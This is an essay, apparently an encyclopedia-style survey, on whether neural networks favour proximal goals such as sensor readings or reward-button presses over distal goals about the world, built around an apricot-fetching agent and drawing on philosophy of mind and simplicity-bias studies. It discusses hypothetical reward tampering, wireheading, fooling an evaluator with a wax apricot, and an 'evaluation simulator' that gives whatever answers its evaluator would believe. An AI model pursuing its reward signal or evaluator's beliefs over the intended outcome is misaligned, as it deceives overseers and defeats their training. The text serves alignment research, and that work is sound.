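# Do Neural Network Inductive Biases Favor Goals Close to the Sensor?

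## Training signals, learned goals and inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. For a system that learns to act, these solutions can be different goals, such as goals about the state of the world, the readings of the system's own sensors, or the feedback its trainers give. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intended, have not settled whether neural networks favor goals about readings and feedback over goals about the world.

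### An apricot, a camera and a button

*Environmental goals*, an undated article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, illustrates the problem with an agent whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video from a camera pointed at the room. A human observer watches the plate and presses a button whenever she sees an apricot on it. Each press gives the agent a reward.

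The apricot affects the agent along a causal chain with two branches:

- apricot → light → pixels → network
- apricot → observer's view → judgement → button → reward → weight update

The first branch's neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes in numbers, here the brightness of each pixel, and outputs numbers that the agent's machinery turns into an action, such as moving an arm. The network's policy is its whole rule for getting from inputs to actions. The second branch belongs to reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, the result is scored with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more probable. The training distribution consists of the situations the agent meets during training and how often it meets each one. For the apricot agent, that might be one kitchen,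 one camera, an attentive observer and an arm too short to reach the button.

The pixels affect the agent's current action, while the reward is used to update its weights. Arbital treats the reward as one of the agent's sensory inputs, which is accurate for some systems. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that received its past reward as an observation. In other systems, only the training program uses the reward, and the network never receives it as input.

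### Reading a goal off behaviour

A learned goal here means whatever best predicts the agent's choices in new situations. Shah and colleagues use a related notion. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if, in a given setting and without further tuning, it amounts to doing that task well. The model need not represent the goal internally or desire it, and the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. The definition of a learned goal refers to new situations because the apricot agent's behaviour in the training kitchen is consistent with many goals.

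The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* takes a similar view. It treats "reward-seeker" as a model of an AI's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions, without assuming that any part inside the AI corresponds to the motivation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) instead works with internally represented goals, which include learned reward models that a planning system uses and any learned representation that plays a similar role.

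The behavioural reading has the practical advantage that it doesn't require examining the network's internals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to pursue an object of a particular colour and shape through mazes, then inferred the agents' preferences from their behaviour in new environments. A weakness of the behavioural reading is that the answer depends on which new situations the experimenters thought to test.

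### Four goals that earn the same reward

While the chain from the apricot is intact, at least four goals fit the agent's training:

1. An apricot is on the plate. This is a distal goal, about the world itself.
2. The camera's pixels look like an apricot on a plate. This is an input-side goal.
3. The observer believes that an apricot is on the plate. This is a feedback-side goal.
4. The button goes down. This is a feedback-side goal too, one step further along.

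An agent with any of these goals fetches an apricot in the training kitchen, so it gets the same reward in each episode whichever goal it has. Another million episodes of the same kind would not distinguish between the goals.

A second Arbital article, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, uses a strawberry to illustrate the point about the input branch. A teacher who shows an AI a strawberry means to convey that a strawberry is among the causes of what the webcam records. The AI could instead learn that a certain arrangement of pixels is a strawberry, in which case a picture held in front of the webcam would also count as one.

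Once the agent can do more than it could in training, it can satisfy some of the goals without satisfying the others. The table lists one ordinary event and three kinds of fakery, and shows which goals each would satisfy. The observer looks at the plate directly, not through the camera.

| Event | Real apricot | Apricot-like pixels | Observer's belief | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent puts an apricot on the plate | yes | yes | yes | yes |
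| Agent puts a convincing wax apricot on the plate | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent holds a photograph of an apricot up to the camera | no | yes | no | no |
| Agent presses the button, plate empty | no | no | no | yes |

The answer matters because an agent given a longer arm and some wax would get better at supplying apricots if it had the first goal, but would have no more use for them if it had the fourth. Arbital concludes that a reward button will not scale to aligning sufficiently advanced agents. It also sketches a toy problem, marked as untested, for observing the goals diverge.

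The last column also shows which cases earn reward, as long as the button still works. If training continued after the agent gained its new abilities, the wax apricot and the direct press would earn reward, but the photograph would not. So "close to the sensor" covers both tampering on the feedback branch, which reward can favour, and fooling only the agent's own camera, which reward does not favour.

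### How far theory settles the choice

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formally define the tie between goals. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if, under every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. They study agents that answer questions, and worry about an "evaluation simulator" that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. The evaluation simulator corresponds to the third goal in the kitchen. They prove that a training method may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as it would make some elsewhere.

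The theorem assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that are optimal in training over the others, so it is hardly surprising that training could produce any of them. The result shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but not how likely it is. Whether real networks and training algorithms come close to meeting this assumption is an empirical question.

Results from ordinary machine learning suggest that the tie matters. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports that D'Amour and colleagues showed a single training pipeline can yield predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently under stress tests. According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), these differences tend to appear as variation between random seeds, the numbers that fix the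 chance elements of a training run. Shah and colleagues say that which of two well-scoring networks emerges depends on both inductive biases and random effects such as the initial weights. A bias toward the button would therefore have to show up across many runs, since a single agent might go for the button by chance.

### Inductive bias and selection pressure

Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another "other than strict consistency ...". *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well that doesn't limit what the model can represent.

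*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces the preference to four components: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method. The training data complicates the question here, because changing it can also change which goal yields more reward. A clean comparison therefore keeps the data fixed and uses goals that yield equal reward.

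Selection pressure is the advantage a goal has when it earns more reward than other goals. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 training episodes, the only fruit within reach is a wax apricot good enough to fool the observer. An agent that cares about real apricots can collect at most 980 rewards, while an agent that cares about the observer's belief can collect 1,000. If training then produces the second agent, the difference in reward explains the result without assuming that networks have an inductive bias toward that agent's goal.

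Friedl and colleagues also have a theorem for this case. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, then every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator. This is a certainty rather than a possibility only because they define a robustly capable agent as one that does as well as possible by the training objective under any shift in conditions, and real agents fall short of that. *The behavioral selection model* points out that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without some of the reward hacks that selection would favour, because those hacks never came up during training.

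That essay predicts an AI's motivations from two factors, how strongly training selects for a motivation and an "implicit prior" over motivations, and compares combining them to Bayesian updating. The prior is broad, including simplicity and speed as well as any habits a language model picked up from imitating text before reinforcement learning. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this approach leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects its motivations, and that reflection might be their dominant cause.

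The selection part has some simple mathematics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how the average level T of any trait changes in one training step:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Here s measures how strongly a given input-output pair displays the trait, and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies that pair's probability. The first term, a covariance, represents selection, in which making an output more likely also makes its traits more common. The second term covers changes in the score itself and is zero for any trait that can be determined from the output alone. In the intact kitchen, fetching an apricot scores the same for "pursues the apricot" as for "pursues the button press". The covariance is therefore the same for both traits, so selection on behaviour cannot distinguish between them.

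Soubki and colleagues also show that the effects of selection can easily be mistaken for inductive bias. They trained a table of probabilities, covering 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and gave some actions a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality and less common when the correlation was negative. A table has essentially no architecture and no preference for simple functions, so the correlation was enough to produce these changes.

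Reinforcement learning can also amplify a model's initial leanings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method for predicting, from a language model's state before reinforcement learning, how its behaviours will change. In each batch, a behaviour gains log-weight in proportion to π · Ā, where π is the share of attempts that show it and Ā is its average advantage, or how far its reward exceeds that of other attempts at the same task. If two behaviours have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains more, so by this formula reinforcement learning would widen a small initial lean even where the reward favours neither. The formula describes behaviours, so it applies to goals that earn equal reward only where those goals leave some trace in the attempt, such as reasoning the model writes out before it acts.

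### Which of the two is in question

Whether networks favour goals close to the sensor is a question about inductive bias, that is, about which goal a network learns when several fit the training signal equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that whether an agent learns the wrong goal depends mostly on whether the biases of the model and the training algorithm prime it to learn a proxy. But much of the evidence mixes the effects of inductive bias with those of selection by the training signal, and this can be hard to spot.

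*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model that learned to answer by position after training on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every label was correct, so "choose the right answer" and "choose A" both fitted the training set perfectly. But a model that can solve only 70 percent of the questions earns an average of 0.7 per question by solving them honestly and 1 by choosing A. Goals that give a perfect agent the same reward can give very different rewards to an agent that makes mistakes, as every agent does early in training.

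*Technical Note*, an old paper on measuring bias in learning algorithms, proposes a way to put bias and selection on one scale. The experimenter first provides training data that support two hypotheses equally on average. A learner that still prefers one of them is biased toward it. To measure the strength of the bias, the experimenter then shifts the evidence toward the other hypothesis. A strongly biased learner adopts that hypothesis only when it is substantially more accurate. For the apricot agent, the experimenter would shift the evidence by varying the number of wax-apricot episodes. If networks are biased toward real apricots, some number of these episodes should overcome the bias, and that number measures its strength. The measurement is fair only if the agent tries the wax apricots during training, because a reward it never collects can't affect what it learns.

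## What makes a goal proximal or distal

Testing whether networks favour goals close to the sensor requires a measure of how close a goal is. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, proposed one in *Locality of goals* (2020). In a model of the world that includes the system, the measure is the radius of the smallest ball, centred on the system, that contains everything one would have to inspect to tell whether the system has achieved its goal. The smaller the radius, the more local the goal. Making one's own sensor read 23 °C is about as local as a goal can get. Keeping the room at 23 °C is less local, and ending deaths from cancer is much less local still.

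Shimi was interested in locality because near and far goals lead to different safety problems. A system whose goal concerns its own input might wirehead, which means tampering with that input to satisfy the goal. If the goal concerns the wider world, wireheading doesn't help, but the system might seize resources to pursue the goal or wreck things the goal leaves out.

### Measuring by radius

Shimi started from two existing ways of sorting goals. One comes from the thermostat example in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). Dennett was willing to grant a thermostat a handful of beliefs and desires, but he didn't think they were about heat, because the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were wired to different devices. As a designer adds cameras and reasoning ability, the mechanism would suit fewer other jobs, until it would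 work only as a controller of room temperature. Dennett would then credit it with beliefs about heat and about that particular room.

The other comes from Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, who suggested it to Shimi in conversation. Draw a boundary around the system, and its goal can be a function of four things:

- the environment, as with most human goals
- the input, as with the simple thermostat
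- the output, as with a robot that just twitches
- the internals, as with a very depressed person whose only goal is to feel good

Many goals mix several of these.

Neither scheme works for the apricot kitchen. Suppose the plate is one metre from the agent and the observer sits four metres away with her button. A goal about the button then has a larger radius than a goal about the apricot, so it counts as less local, even though the button comes between the apricot and the reward in the causal chain. Hubinger's kinds don't separate the two goals either, since the plate and the button are both in the environment.

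A reader who commented on Shimi's essay raised other problems. The radius depends on what happens to the world, so a goal about the temperature of a room isn't very local if somebody moves the room to the other side of the continent. In the worst case, the radius has no limit. Caring about a single vase at the far side of the galaxy also gets the same score as caring about the whole galaxy. The reader suspected that nearly every goal about the environment would have a locality of zero and every other goal a locality of about one, so the number would add nothing to the labels.

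The same reader's more basic objection was that a system only ever checks its input, memory and outputs, never the world itself. On this view, a goal "about the environment" is only shorthand for a goal about all three together. If that is right, every goal is equally local, and it makes no sense to ask whether networks favour nearby ones.

Using memory to check whether a goal has been met doesn't make the goal one about memory. Someone who wonders whether she locked the door consults her memory, but her goal is a locked door. She would turn down a pill that gave her the memory of locking it but left it unlocked. So the evidence a system uses to check its goal can differ from the goal itself, and the difference shows when the system has a chance to tamper with the evidence.

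### Position in the causal chain

Shimi's definition already allows the model of the world to be a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Distance can then be measured in arrows instead of metres. In the kitchen example, each step in the causal chain is a node, such as the apricot, the pixels or the button.

An intervention sets a node to some value regardless of its usual causes. For example, holding a photograph up to a camera sets the pixels this way. An agent's goal is at whichever node determines its choices when interventions force a trade-off between the nodes.

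Let v_k(a) be 1 if action a would leave node k in its goal state, and 0 otherwise. In the training kitchen the nodes agree, meaning that v_k(a) is the same for every k, for any action the agent can take. Suppose we then change the kitchen so that the nodes disagree, but keep all the actions equally easy. The agent's goal is at node k if it nearly always chooses a over b when v_k(a) = 1 and v_k(b) = 0, whatever the values of the other nodes. We say "nearly always" because real agents make mistakes. Some agents will also respond to several nodes, for example by preferring one real apricot to one button press but not to ten. Their goals have to be described by a set of weights on the nodes instead of a single node.

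The definition is about the outcomes of an agent's actions, not its reaction to what it currently sees. A network without memory computes its output from its current input alone, so if an experimenter swaps the apricot for wax and keeps every pixel the same, the output can't change. By that test, every such network would have an input-side goal, whatever it actually pursued. An experimenter can instead show the agent an apricot in a bowl and a photograph of an apricot on the counter. The agent can predict from its current pixels that fetching the fruit will put an apricot on the plate, while lifting the photograph will only put apricot-like pixels in its camera. An agent that pursues apricots and an agent that pursues pixels would then act differently on identical input, which answers the objection that every check depends on the input.

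For the agent's choice to be evidence about its goal, the agent must also be able to tell the outcomes apart, either from its input or from something it learned earlier. If it has never come across wax fruit and carries a wax apricot to the plate, it might have a goal about real apricots and be mistaken.

Looking for the node that correlates best with the agent's internal states would give the wrong answer, although it would be easier. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián criticise theories on which a brain state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical dependence on. Their example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. Its activity will normally correlate better with the earlier neural activity that triggers it than with the faces, so these theories imply that it represents that neural activity. A correlational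 measure of goals would likewise find proximal goals in networks whether or not networks favour them.

*Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes a demonstration in which correlation misleads in the opposite way. A red ball on a screen drifts from side to side, changes shape and rocks, each because of a separate disturbance. A participant moves a slider that affects all three aspects equally, and uses it to hold one of them constant for a minute. A computer then identifies which aspect the participant was controlling, almost always correctly. The slider correlates best with the two aspects the participant wasn't controlling, because its movements cancel the disturbance to the chosen aspect but still change the other two. The chosen aspect can be identified because it hardly varies despite being constantly disturbed. Since all three aspects are on the screen,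 the demonstration can't distinguish a goal about the screen from a goal about something behind it.

### Two ways of being close

A goal can be close to the network in two ways because the causal chain has two branches. A goal about the pixels is one arrow from the network on the input branch. A goal about the button is two arrows from the weight update on the feedback branch, with only the reward in between.

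Nodes can be ordered by proximity along a single branch, but not across the two branches. The button is closer to the weight update than the observer's judgement is, however finely one draws the graph. But there is no fact about whether the pixels are closer than the button, and counting nodes can't settle it. Someone could add the lens and the image sensor to the input branch, or the nerves in the observer's finger to the feedback branch, and the counts would change while the kitchen stayed the same. The claim that networks favour nearby goals is therefore two claims, one for each branch, and one could be true without the other.

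The pixels reach the network at every step, but a network can pursue button presses only if it can predict them, perhaps because the observer's hand is in view or because it has learned about the button from another source.

The branches meet when an agent observes its past reward, as Shah and colleagues' agent did. An experimenter could still separate them by changing the copy of the reward that the agent sees but not the number that the training program uses.

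### Time, means and appearance

Distance along the causal chain is different from distance in time, though the two are easy to confuse. Shimi noticed that if the model of the world includes time, the radius also measures how far into the past or future one must look. A robot that just twitches has a smaller radius than one that wants to maximise its twitching over the next two seconds. He separates this from whether a goal ends once the system achieves it, as a wish for one ice cream does, or goes on indefinitely, like world peace. Wanting, at every moment, to have an ice cream within four hours is a goal that looks only a short way ahead but never ends. In causal terms, having an apricot on the plate one second from now is a distal goal, while receiving apricot-like pixels for a thousand years is still an input-side goal.

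The distinction between proximal and distal goals is also separate from the one between means and ends. Powers and colleagues describe a person with a finger on the button beside a door. She is ringing the bell, but that may be a means of getting Aunt Mary to open the door, or of delivering pamphlets. Similarly, an agent that pursues apricots might press the observer's button if it had learned that she puts out more fruit after each press, and an agent that pursues presses will fetch apricots as long as doing so leads to presses. Seeing an agent press the button therefore isn't enough to identify its goal. One would have to break the connection between presses and apricots and see whether the agent keeps pressing.

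Even the agent's movements can be a poor guide to its goal. In another of their demonstrations, participants use a mouse to move a white dot around the sides of a red rectangle. The program distorts the link between mouse and dot so that the hand has to move in an almost perfect circle. Participants still feel that they are tracing a rectangle, even when they know their hand is moving in a circle.

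Finally, a feature can be simple without being close to the network. The orange of an apricot's skin is simple, but it is a property of the apricot, which is far from the network. The set of all pixel patterns that would pass for an apricot, from any angle and in any light, is very close to the network but extremely complicated.

### The frog and its retina

Philosophers of mind face a version of this problem. A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, and often catches a fly. Some state of its visual system triggers the flick, but it isn't obvious what that state represents. It could be a fly, frog food, a small dark moving thing, or a pattern on the frog's own retina.

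Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* separates two questions about what a toad represents when it sees a worm. "Worm", "edible snack" and "small elongated object" all describe the thing in front of the toad, and philosophers call the choice among these descriptions the vertical problem. The horizontal problem, or distality problem, is the choice between the worm and the retina, a different object further along the causal chain. It corresponds to the choice between apricots and pixels.

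Many of the answers are teleosemantic, meaning that they base what a state represents on its function, usually whatever natural selection or learning favoured it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that function alone doesn't settle whether a state represents something distal or proximal. Frogs respond to flies by responding to patterns on their retinas, so selection for responding to flies was also selection for responding to those patterns. The kitchen example has the same ambiguity, with reward in place of natural selection.

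Fred Dretske illustrated the tie between proximal and distal readings in 1986 with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive, but a bar magnet can draw them up to their deaths. Either the bacteria are wrong about the oxygen or they are right about the local magnetic field, and Dretske thought that nothing settles which. A second way of detecting the same thing doesn't help much, because the state could represent "this signal or that one". Dretske therefore required that the creature be able to learn new ways of detecting it, with no fixed limit. Garson imagines a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can learn to detect them by smell as well. No fixed list of stimuli covers everything that might come to trigger its snake state, so the snake is the remaining candidate for what that state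 represents.

The usual objection to Dretske's answer is that it rules out innate perception, since an animal that sees without having learned to would represent nothing beyond its own senses. *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte, 2022) also rejects the answer, both on empirical grounds and because of a problem about response functions that change.

Ruth Millikan instead decides what the state represents by looking at the system that uses it. The function of the frog's prey-catching system is to feed the frog, and retinal images don't feed frogs, so the state represents frog food. Critics object that an infected fly doesn't benefit a frog much either, and that by this reasoning the state should represent uninfected food with no crow next to it.

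Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan is closer to the question about networks. He imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which inherit a mutation that makes them respond to red and enjoy it. These kimu climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the kimu represent places without snorf. But they would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag in it.

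Millikan accepts the odd conclusion about what the kimu represent, but that conclusion is useless for predicting what they will do. The flag is the kind of intervention the causal definition calls for. It shows that the kimu pursue red rather than safety, but not whether they pursue red things or just red light in their eyes.

Karen Neander argues that a toad's visual state represents the worm rather than the retinal pattern, because selection favoured responding to the pattern as a means of responding to the worm, and not the other way round. But this rule can pick out a cause that is too distal. Garson reports Schulte's counterexample, in which insects turn red when they eat potassium and toads that need potassium evolve to snap at red insects. Responding to red is then a means of responding to potassium, so Neander's rule would make the toad's visual state represent a hidden nutrient,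 although she wanted such states to represent visible surfaces.

Schulte's own solution appeals to perceptual constancy, the ability to register a stable property of an object while the sensory input changes. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes Schulte's example of an elongated object one centimetre high. Its image on a toad's retina is 2 degrees high when the object is far away and 32 degrees high when it is near, yet the same cells respond. The object is present every time, but no single retinal pattern is. Schulte recognised that a long list of retinal patterns joined by "or" would also fit every case. He excludes such lists by accepting only the most natural cause, a restriction Garson considers ad hoc.

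Balthazar's more damaging objection is that constancy itself depends on something in the input staying constant. His example is a visual system that treats the brightest region in view as white. A white surface and a grey one that reflects half as much light lie under the same lamp. When the lamp dims, both regions get darker, but the white one still sends twice as much light to the eye, so it still looks white. The system relies on a property of the input, being the brightest region, that the white surface keeps as the lamp dims. But if the lighting is uneven, with 3 units falling on the white surface and 9 on the grey, the eye receives 3 units from the white surface and 4.5 from the grey, and the system takes the grey one for white.

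For networks, constancy therefore rules out only the crudest input-side goals, such as one fixed arrangement of pixels. It may make tracking apricots useful to a network, but the network's goal could still be about some complicated function of the pixels.

These answers all concern perception, which belongs to the input branch. David Papineau's theory of desire faces the same difficulty on the feedback side. On his theory, a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. But a desire for food leads to eating, then nutrients, then survival, and selection favoured the whole series. Training the apricot agent likewise favours the fruit on the plate, the observer's belief and the button press.

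Teleosemantic theories could apply to networks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on Nicholas Shea's view that the functions that determine content need not come from biological evolution. But these theories mostly assign content by history. On the standard versions, Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that forms by accident, has no thoughts. Likewise, if two networks had identical weights but one was trained and the other assembled by chance, only the trained one's states would have content, though both networks would do the same things with a wax apricot. The causal definition uses an agent's choices and ignores its history because the aim here is to predict what the agent will do.

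### Hard cases

The thermostat looks like the easiest case. Powers and colleagues hold that all behaviour is the control of perception, and their equations show how this works in a simple device. Let Q be the room's temperature, p = K·Q the sensor's reading and r the setting. With a constant outside disturbance D, the loop settles at

p = G/(1 + G) · r + K·K_d·D/(1 + G)

where K_d is the strength of the disturbance's effect and G is the loop gain, or how strongly a signal affects itself by going round the loop. When G is large, p is almost equal to r whatever the weather, so Q is close to r/K. If the sensor starts to read 10 percent too high, a thermostat set to 23 will hold its reading at 23 and let the room settle at about 20.9 °C.

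The thermostat controls its reading, and it controls the room only while the sensor is accurate. It has no information about whether the sensor is accurate, so "pursues a warm room and is mistaken" and "pursues a reading of 23" predict the same behaviour. Calling the goal proximal is just the simpler description. The same may be true of many small networks. Dennett's improved thermostat has a camera and could see someone holding a match under its sensor. The two descriptions would then predict different behaviour, because only a device pursuing a warm room would have reason to discount the reading.

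It is less clear that people control only their perceptions. Shimi thinks most human goals are about the environment because people tend to refuse wireheading. The reader who commented on his essay thought that people refuse only when the choice is explicit, and that self-deception is wireheading that nobody notices. If so, the same person could pursue goals about the environment when she chooses deliberately and goals about her own perceptions the rest of the time.

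A score shown on a game's screen belongs to both branches. The program typically keeps the score in memory, draws it as digits on the input side, and calculates the reward from the stored number on the feedback side. Displaying false digits would separate the two. Finding that the network attends to the digits wouldn't show that they are its goal, since it might use them only to work out how the game is going. Researchers often study such attention with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used counterfactual tests on Atari games to check claims based on these maps, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining.

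"Reach the right-hand wall" is a mistaken goal but not a proximal one. An agent might learn it because the coin it was supposed to collect always lay at that end of the level, as in the game CoinRun. The wall is an object in the world, just as the coin is, and isn't a step in the causal chain from the coin to the pixels or from the coin to the reward. An agent that runs past the coin to the wall therefore provides no evidence of a bias towards goals close to the sensor.

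Choosing between colour and shape is an example of the vertical problem. If an agent trained to find red balls prefers a red cube to a blue ball, it has favoured one property of an object over another that is no farther from the network. An experimenter could test distance instead by shining a red light on a white ball. The pixels would be red although the ball was white, so an agent that understood the lighting would have to choose between pursuing red pixels and pursuing red balls.

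The radius works least well for an evaluator's belief, which is a state of the world inside someone else's head and may be thousands of miles from the computer. In the kitchen example, the belief still counts as proximal because it lies between the apricot and the reward. But a belief can be distal in another setting. If designers train an agent to teach pupils history and reward it according to their exam marks, the pupils' beliefs are the distal goal and the marks are the proximal one.

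## The argument from simplicity

One reason to expect networks to favour goals close to the sensor is that such goals may be simpler. The argument has three premises:

1. Training tends to find the simplest function that fits the data.
2. An agent with a simpler goal computes a simpler function.
3. Proximal goals are simpler than distal ones.

If all three premises are true, training favours proximal goals even when every goal earns the same reward. The first premise has a lot of experimental support, though nearly all of it comes from classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. The other two have much less support.

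### What counts as simple

Researchers use at least four measures of how simple a function is:

- Description length is the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers usually compress a list of the function's outputs and measure the result.
- Frequency under random weights is how often a network turns out to compute the function when someone picks its weights at random.
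- Low-frequency functions, in the sense of "frequency" that applies to sound waves, are ones whose output changes slowly as the input changes.
- The number of linear pieces is how many straight segments a boundary needs to separate the categories.

Each measure has its own evidence. For example, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports Rahaman and colleagues' finding that networks learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones.

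The measures often agree. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, compared several in a small network and found that they all correlated, although they differed in which regularities they picked up. But the measures can also disagree. "Is the number of 1s in this string odd?" has a very short description, yet changing any digit changes the answer, so the function has the highest possible frequency. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies functions of this kind. It describes earlier work in which researchers constructed noisy data sets that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, fail to learn from because their simplicity bias is so strong. A goal that can be stated briefly in English could therefore still be hard for a network to learn.

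### Networks with random weights

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. If most settings give simple functions, an algorithm that chooses roughly at random from the settings that fit the data will usually produce a simple function.

Their test network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some came up again and again. The curve that fits their counts gives the r-th most common function a probability of

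P(r) = 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸)

This puts the most common function at about one draw in 89, and implies that probabilities vary over about 39 orders of magnitude. (That range is an extrapolation, because no feasible sample reaches the rare end.) The common functions all had short descriptions, in line with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the approximate description length of the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f.

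Of course, nobody trains networks by drawing weights at random. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD picks roughly evenly among the settings that fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, put the same idea in terms of Bayes' rule. If two functions f₁ and f₂ both fit the training data S perfectly, then

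P(f₁ | S) / P(f₂ | S) = P(f₁) / P(f₂)

The data can't change the odds between two functions that fit it equally well, as in the intact kitchen example. Any bias the network had toward one of them before training therefore remains afterward.

Earlier researchers couldn't vary the simplicity bias much, so they couldn't rule out that some other property of networks explained their results. Mingard and colleagues varied it by changing the size of the random starting weights. In networks that use tanh as the activation function (the fixed curve each unit applies to its total input), larger starting weights weaken the bias. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training data. The strongly biased network typically found functions simpler than the correct one, while the weakly biased network typically found more complex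 ones and made many more mistakes when the correct function was simple.

Their results also complicate premise 1. The number of functions with description length K grows like 2ᴷ, while the probability of each one shrinks like 2⁻ᴷ. These effects cancel, so a strongly biased network with random weights is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. It favours each simple function over each complex one, but doesn't favour simple functions as a group. The weakly biased network mostly produced complex functions because there are so many of them, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function.

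For goals, this means that a goal's probability depends on how many policies pursue it as well as how simple those policies are. Many policies pursue apricots but differ in how they behave and what mistakes they make. If P(f) is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, then 1,024 policies that each take ten more bits to describe are together as likely as one simpler policy. A distal goal could make up for a longer description if enough different policies pursued it.

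*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) examines the assumption that SGD samples evenly, on which two earlier studies seemed to conflict. In one, with at most 32 training examples, networks with randomly drawn weights that fit the data did worse on new examples than networks trained by SGD. In the other, which used far more data, most of the weight settings that fit did about as well as SGD or better. Pakman and colleagues used 30, 300 and 600 training images and found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. So the parameter-function map may be a good guide to what training finds when data are plentiful, but SGD has a substantial bias of its own when they are scarce.

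### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces needed to separate the categories, and found an extreme bias toward simple features. In one of their data sets, each example has 50 features, any one of which is enough to identify the category. The first feature is positive for one category and negative for the other, so a single cut separates them. The other 49 have values in five bands that alternate between the categories, so each needs four cuts.

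To find out which features a trained network relied on, the researchers shuffled a feature's values between examples, which breaks the feature's link with the category. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones did not change it. Even with 249 complex features and one simple one, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100 percent accuracy using the complex ones, which shows that the complex features could be learned.

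The group then tried images with a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection on top and a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection below. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image-recognition networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, although one, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

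The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made it uninformative in 10 percent of examples, so a network relying on it alone could reach at most 95 percent accuracy. They also gave the networks seven-band features that were always accurate. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95 percent, although the seven-band features would have allowed 100 percent.

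These data sets are artificial because, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, there is no general and rigorous definition of a "feature", so researchers use data in which the features are easy to define. A more serious problem for the argument about goals is that the digit is no closer to the network than the photograph, since both are blocks of pixels in the same image. The experiment shows a preference for simplicity, but showing a preference for nearness would require separate evidence.

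How long does a network stick with a simple but less accurate feature? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as an attempt to compress the data. On their account, a network settles on the model p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p)

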